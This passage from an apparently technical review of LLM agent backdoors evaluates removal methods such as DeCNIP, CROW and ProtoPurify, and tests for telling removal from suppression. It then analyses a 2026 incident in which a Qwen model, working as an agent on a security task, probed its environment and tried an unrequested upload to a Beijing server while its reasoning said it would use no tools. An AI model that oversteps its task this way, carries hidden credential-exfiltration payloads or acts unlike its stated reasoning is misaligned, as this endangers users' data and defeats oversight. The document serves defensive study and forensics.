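Pruning tries to disable the backdoor by weakening a few neurons. DeCNIP, the method that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for three-token strings that make the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation A on those triggered requests with its average on normal ones. One of its rules selects neuron j if both activations are positive and

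A_trig(j) − A_normal(j) > η and [A_trig(j) − A_normal(j)] / A_normal(j) > λ

The thresholds η and λ control how unusual a neuron must be for the method to select it. The method selects about 0.1% of neurons and multiplies their weights by a small factor.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four kinds of attack, including one triggered by "Current year: 2024". DeCNIP reduced average attack success with the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%, while ordinary pruning left it at 29.9% and fine-tuning at 22.6%. In Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models kept about 97% of their performance in conversation, programming and general instructions.

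These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check. The strings looked nothing like the real triggers. Similar searches can also find strings that bypass refusals in models without a backdoor, so finding such a string isn't evidence of a backdoor. The results also depend heavily on the factor used to weaken neurons, since very small values badly damaged the models. The paper gives this factor as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

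DeCNIP's search for a trigger relies on harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The date-triggered agents upload keys during harmless requests, so there is no refusal to bypass, and DeCNIP would need a different search to find their trigger.

#### Purification without a clean reference

General purification would suit an adopter best, because it doesn't require guessing the trigger or payload. One such method, CROW, fine-tunes the model on a little clean data while making its activations change more smoothly from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause abrupt changes. It needs no clean copy of the model. CROW did poorly in other researchers' tests. After its use, attacks still succeeded 76% to 91% of the time in Iwahana and colleagues' Llama models and 44.6% of the time on average in the DeCNIP comparison.

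Li and Kim (2026) propose another method that needs neither prior knowledge nor a clean reference. Bouger and colleagues list it among the computationally intensive approaches. Other purification methods use clean models. *Lethe* (2025) trains a new model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors have in common, then suppresses matching parts of the suspect model's weight update. Anyone using it would have to obtain or build those pairs, and a new kind of backdoor might not resemble the ones in them.

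Removal methods also do worse on attacks their designers did not choose. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used AI agents to generate natural-looking poisoned data, some of which taught models to give biased recommendations or make false statements. None of the removal methods it tested fully suppressed these backdoors.

### Telling removal from suppression

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal in a way that a defender can test. If θ is the backdoored model and θ′ the cleaned one, then

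p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

The cleaned model should respond to a prompt containing the trigger as the old model responded to the same prompt without it. This is stricter than checking that the payload is gone. A model that refuses the request whenever the trigger appears fails, because it still responds to the trigger. Some of Huang and colleagues' agents similarly continued to announce the second trigger every time, although they no longer carried out its payload. Another cleaned agent behaved normally but still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers.

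A payload that has stopped appearing may also come back after more training. The pirate models would have passed a test immediately after cleaning and failed it after being trained to speak normally again. Anyone who trains a cleaned model further, for example by fine-tuning it on company data, should therefore repeat the test on the final version.

Another check is to measure how quickly the model relearns the payload. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to unlearn dangerous knowledge. Repeated training on two examples restored an average of 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent adversarial training. A defender can train the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on the same few triggered examples. If the cleaned model learns the payload much faster, some of the backdoor probably remains.

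All of these checks are easy when the defender knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't can plant a test backdoor before cleaning, keep its trigger out of the cleaning data and check whether the backdoor survives. The test backdoor should resemble the suspected one in trigger, payload and training. For a tool-calling agent, the defender should measure executed calls on tasks unlike those used for cleaning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) sets up a similar test for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the year is 2025. The defender does not know the trigger, and the test uses a programming language absent from the cleaning data. A result from a planted backdoor applies directly only to that backdoor, and the attacker's may be harder to remove.

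*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) recommends applying the same defence to a matched clean model to measure fairly how much ability the defence removes. In its tests on image classifiers, fine-tuning appeared to lower the accuracy of poisoned models by 2.1 points, but it lowered the accuracy of clean models by only 0.13 points.

Sampling an agent at high temperature without the trigger, before and after further training, can reveal that a backdoor survived. If the agent still uploads credentials in some of these runs, the training failed to remove the backdoor. If the uploads stop, the backdoor may still remain, because the model may have learned to respond only to the exact trigger, as the "Sleeper Agents" models did after adversarial training.

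## Deciding whether an incident was a backdoor

When an agent takes a harmful, unrequested action, a backdoor is only one possible cause. In October 2026, an agent running a model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether a backdoor was responsible. The published evidence fits an accident better, but most of the tests that would distinguish the two are missing.

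### The upload attempt

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own language models, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has had open weights since August 2026, as an agent in an isolated environment. On 26 October, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that the model had tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing. The reasoning it generated just before the attempt included a statement that it would use no tools.

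The task came from a Microsoft benchmark of security work. In *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, Franzen (2026) reports that the model was supposed to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with the program curl and then runs it. Instead, the model inspected temporary files, the available utilities and the machine's DNS settings, then tried to upload a fixed test string with curl. The upload included none of the information the model had just gathered, and the test environment blocked the connection.

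Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. It estimated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

Alibaba was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours. It had not replied to Franzen when he published, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that The Register got no answer either. The company does not appear to have explained the incident publicly since.

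Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers, and in its post it also calls for governments to set rules on where models come from. Both are good reasons to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the recorded run, which Cohere released with the raw tokens and a script for continuing it.

A habit from training is a more plausible explanation for the upload than some developers' argument that the model was trying out suspicious activity to test its detection rule. Franzen points out that the rule covered downloading and running a script, which an upload does not imitate. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments. If those environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Cohere co-founder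 Ivan Zhang said his company's models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators.

Cornelißen, citing The Register, reports that the reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. This suggests that the mismatch between the reasoning and the action came from a malfunction rather than concealment, although a single recording can't establish that.

### Where the replays started

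Cohere looked for the cause by giving the model the start of its own command and sampling hundreds of completions. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that 23% to 36% of them contacted the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk:

| Completions that contain | Without the option | With the option |
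|---|---|---|
| A web address | 4% | 92% |
| A host on Cohere's watchlist | 0.5% | 23% |

Most of the 46-fold rise in watchlist hosts has a simpler explanation than a trigger. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, and web addresses became 23 times as common. If every watchlist host appeared in a web address, these hosts' share of addresses only doubled, from about one in eight before the change to one in four afterwards. This smaller increase concerns downloads, not uploads.

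The security company Check Point published its own investigation, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), three days after Cohere's report. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells products for securing AI agents. Wes describes the method in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). The investigators kept the recorded context and the upload command up to and including the test string, then had the model complete the command 64 times, varying only the random sampling. The completions named 52 different hosts, some invalid or apparently local.

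The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in 20% of the replays. This is fairly strong evidence against a memorised destination. A memorised command should be easiest for a model to complete when most of it is already there, and the date-triggered agents sent their uploads to the same address every time. The finding may not be independent of Cohere's, because Cornelißen had already described 64 generated addresses in Cohere's material, including Amazon and Microsoft hosts.

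The model was already making the upload when each replay began, so the replays do not measure how often the upload recurs. In a second experiment, the investigators started from an earlier point and swapped the order of two download programs, curl and wget, in a command that checks which are installed. The swap changed how often the model then used curl on the network. This experiment also began inside a tool call, a limit that Check Point acknowledges.

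| Start of the replay | What it measures | Result for the Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | How often the task leads to an upload | One re-run, which produced a correct rule |
| Just before the upload call | How often this exact context leads to an upload | None reported |
| Inside the call, before the address | Where an upload already under way would go | 52 hosts in 64 replays |

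The missing result in the middle row matters most because a re-run from the user's request can take a different path and not reproduce the tool results or reasoning that came before the upload. If one of those contained a trigger, the trigger would be absent from the re-run.

### A procedure for investigators

An organisation that finds an unexplained call in its own logs can do better than this if it saves the evidence before anyone updates the model or cleans up the machine.

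1. Save the full context and the exact weights. The context should include the raw tokens the model received, not just the harness's log. The date, the sampling settings and the versions of the harness and inference engine also belong in the record.
2. Read everything that entered the context from outside, including files, tool results and stored memory. If some text asks for the harmful action, remove it and replay the run to test for a prompt injection.
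3. Replay the run many times in a sandbox, both from the user's request and from just before the harmful call. Use the original sampling settings, because greedy decoding would produce nearly the same run each time.
4. Change one element at a time, such as the date, a file name, the tool list or the chat template.
5. Give the same context to the base model and to several unrelated models. If the original developer is under suspicion, the base may contain the same backdoor, which makes the unrelated models more important.
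6. Compare the harmful calls with one another, especially their destinations.

The explanations predict different results, although none of these patterns is certain.

| Test | Planted backdoor | Agent's own error | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the same context | Usually recurs often | Often rare, and takes varying forms | Recurs as often as the model obeys the text |
| Change one element | Stops when the trigger is gone | Becomes somewhat more or less common | Stops when the hostile text is gone |
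| Run unrelated models | They behave normally | Some may make the same error | Some obey it too |
| Compare destinations | Usually the same | Often different | The one in the hostile text |

The second row needs careful interpretation because swapping the order of curl and wget, a trivial edit, changed the model's behaviour. A moderate change in frequency is therefore weak evidence of a trigger. A rise from 5% to 10% may only reflect language models' sensitivity to wording, but a jump from almost never to almost always, like the one the year caused in *SilentCall*, needs an explanation.

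Nobody had published a comparison with unrelated models when Cornelißen and Franzen wrote about the Qwen incident. Running one would take little effort. If Llama or DeepSeek models also attempted uploads in the same context, a backdoor specific to Qwen would become much less likely.

### What a run of clean replays can establish

Suppose an investigator replays the context n times and the harmful action never recurs. Solving the formula for high-temperature sampling for the rate p gives the 95% upper bound:

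p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent replays without a recurrence | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If Check Point had started its 64 replays before the tool call and seen no upload, the upload rate in that context could still have been as high as 4.6%. That result would be strong evidence against a backdoor that fires nearly every time its trigger appears, but not against an occasional error.

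Cohere's single clean re-run makes a backdoor that fires on 99.6% of triggered requests very unlikely, if the user's request alone contained the trigger. It doesn't rule out a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, which fired 23% of the time, because a model with that backdoor would pass a single re-run 77% of the time.

The overall rate of one in 100,000 does little to show whether an incident was a backdoor, because it is an average over many different tasks. If a share q of calls contains a trigger and the payload then appears with probability a, the overall rate is qa. A backdoor that always fires on a trigger found in one of every 100,000 calls therefore has the same overall rate as an error that occurs at random in one of every 100,000 calls. Replaying the original context distinguishes them, because the backdoor would recur almost every time and the random error almost never would.

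The figure is also imprecise. If it came from one upload in just over 100,000 calls, the 95% upper bound would be nearly five in 100,000.

Differences between two versions of a context can also arise by chance. Suppose an agent uploads a file in three of 64 replays of the original context, and in none of 64 replays with a certain document removed. If the document had no effect, all three uploads would still fall in the first group about 12% of the time. An investigator who tries 20 such changes will probably find a few differences like this, and should retest any promising one with new replays.

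### Why recurrence does not settle intent

Behavior that a model learned by accident can recur reliably. For example, if a model's training environment always offered a particular tool and always saved files to the same storage account, the model might later upload files to that account whenever it saw that tool, and only then. Replays can establish that a model follows such a rule, but not why the model learned it.

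A backdoor may have caused an incident even if the incident does not recur. The trigger may have been a date that has passed, a web page that has changed or a file that someone has deleted.

Evidence about the destination can help more in judging intent. When Franzen queried the storage container named in the Qwen upload, Alibaba's cloud service reported that it did not exist. This is consistent with an invented address, although the container could have existed on the day of the test, and Cohere had not established who, if anyone, controlled it. The harmless test string is also some evidence against theft, but an attacker might test a connection before sending anything valuable, and Constantin reports that the model did check whether its upload had worked.

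An operator can act before deciding whether an incident was a backdoor. Wes argues that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until someone has investigated. That seems right, since an accidental upload of real credentials does the same damage as a planned one. Cornelißen also suggests blocking agents from the internal address that supplies cloud access keys (169.254.169.254) and logging refused calls as well as successful ones. Cohere noticed the Qwen upload only because it could see what its sandbox had blocked.

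### Confirmed cases outside research

In the studies by Pallakonda, Syros, Hu, Huang and their colleagues, the researchers poisoned the backdoored agents' models themselves. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* is a similar demonstration by a company, whose staff fine-tuned a Qwen model to respond to a secret phrase. Mithril Security's altered GPT-J-6B reached a public site, but it was also a demonstration. None of these is a confirmed attack on real users, and neither is the Qwen incident.

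This gives little idea of how common such attacks are. Many could go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice one may blame a prompt injection or stolen passwords and never examine the model.

To confirm a case, investigators would need two findings, the first being that the behaviour comes from the model's weights. Other teams, using the same model file and context, would have to see the harmful tool call appear under a stated condition and stop without it. Investigators would also have to rule out the chat template, the agent's memory and malware in the surrounding software as causes.

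The second finding is that someone planted the behaviour. If a stranger uploaded the copy, comparing it with the official weights might be enough to show tampering. A backdoor from the original developer would be much harder to prove, and investigators would probably need the poisoned training examples, records of the training run or testimony from someone involved. Proof that the attacker controlled the destination and collected stolen data there would also be strong evidence.
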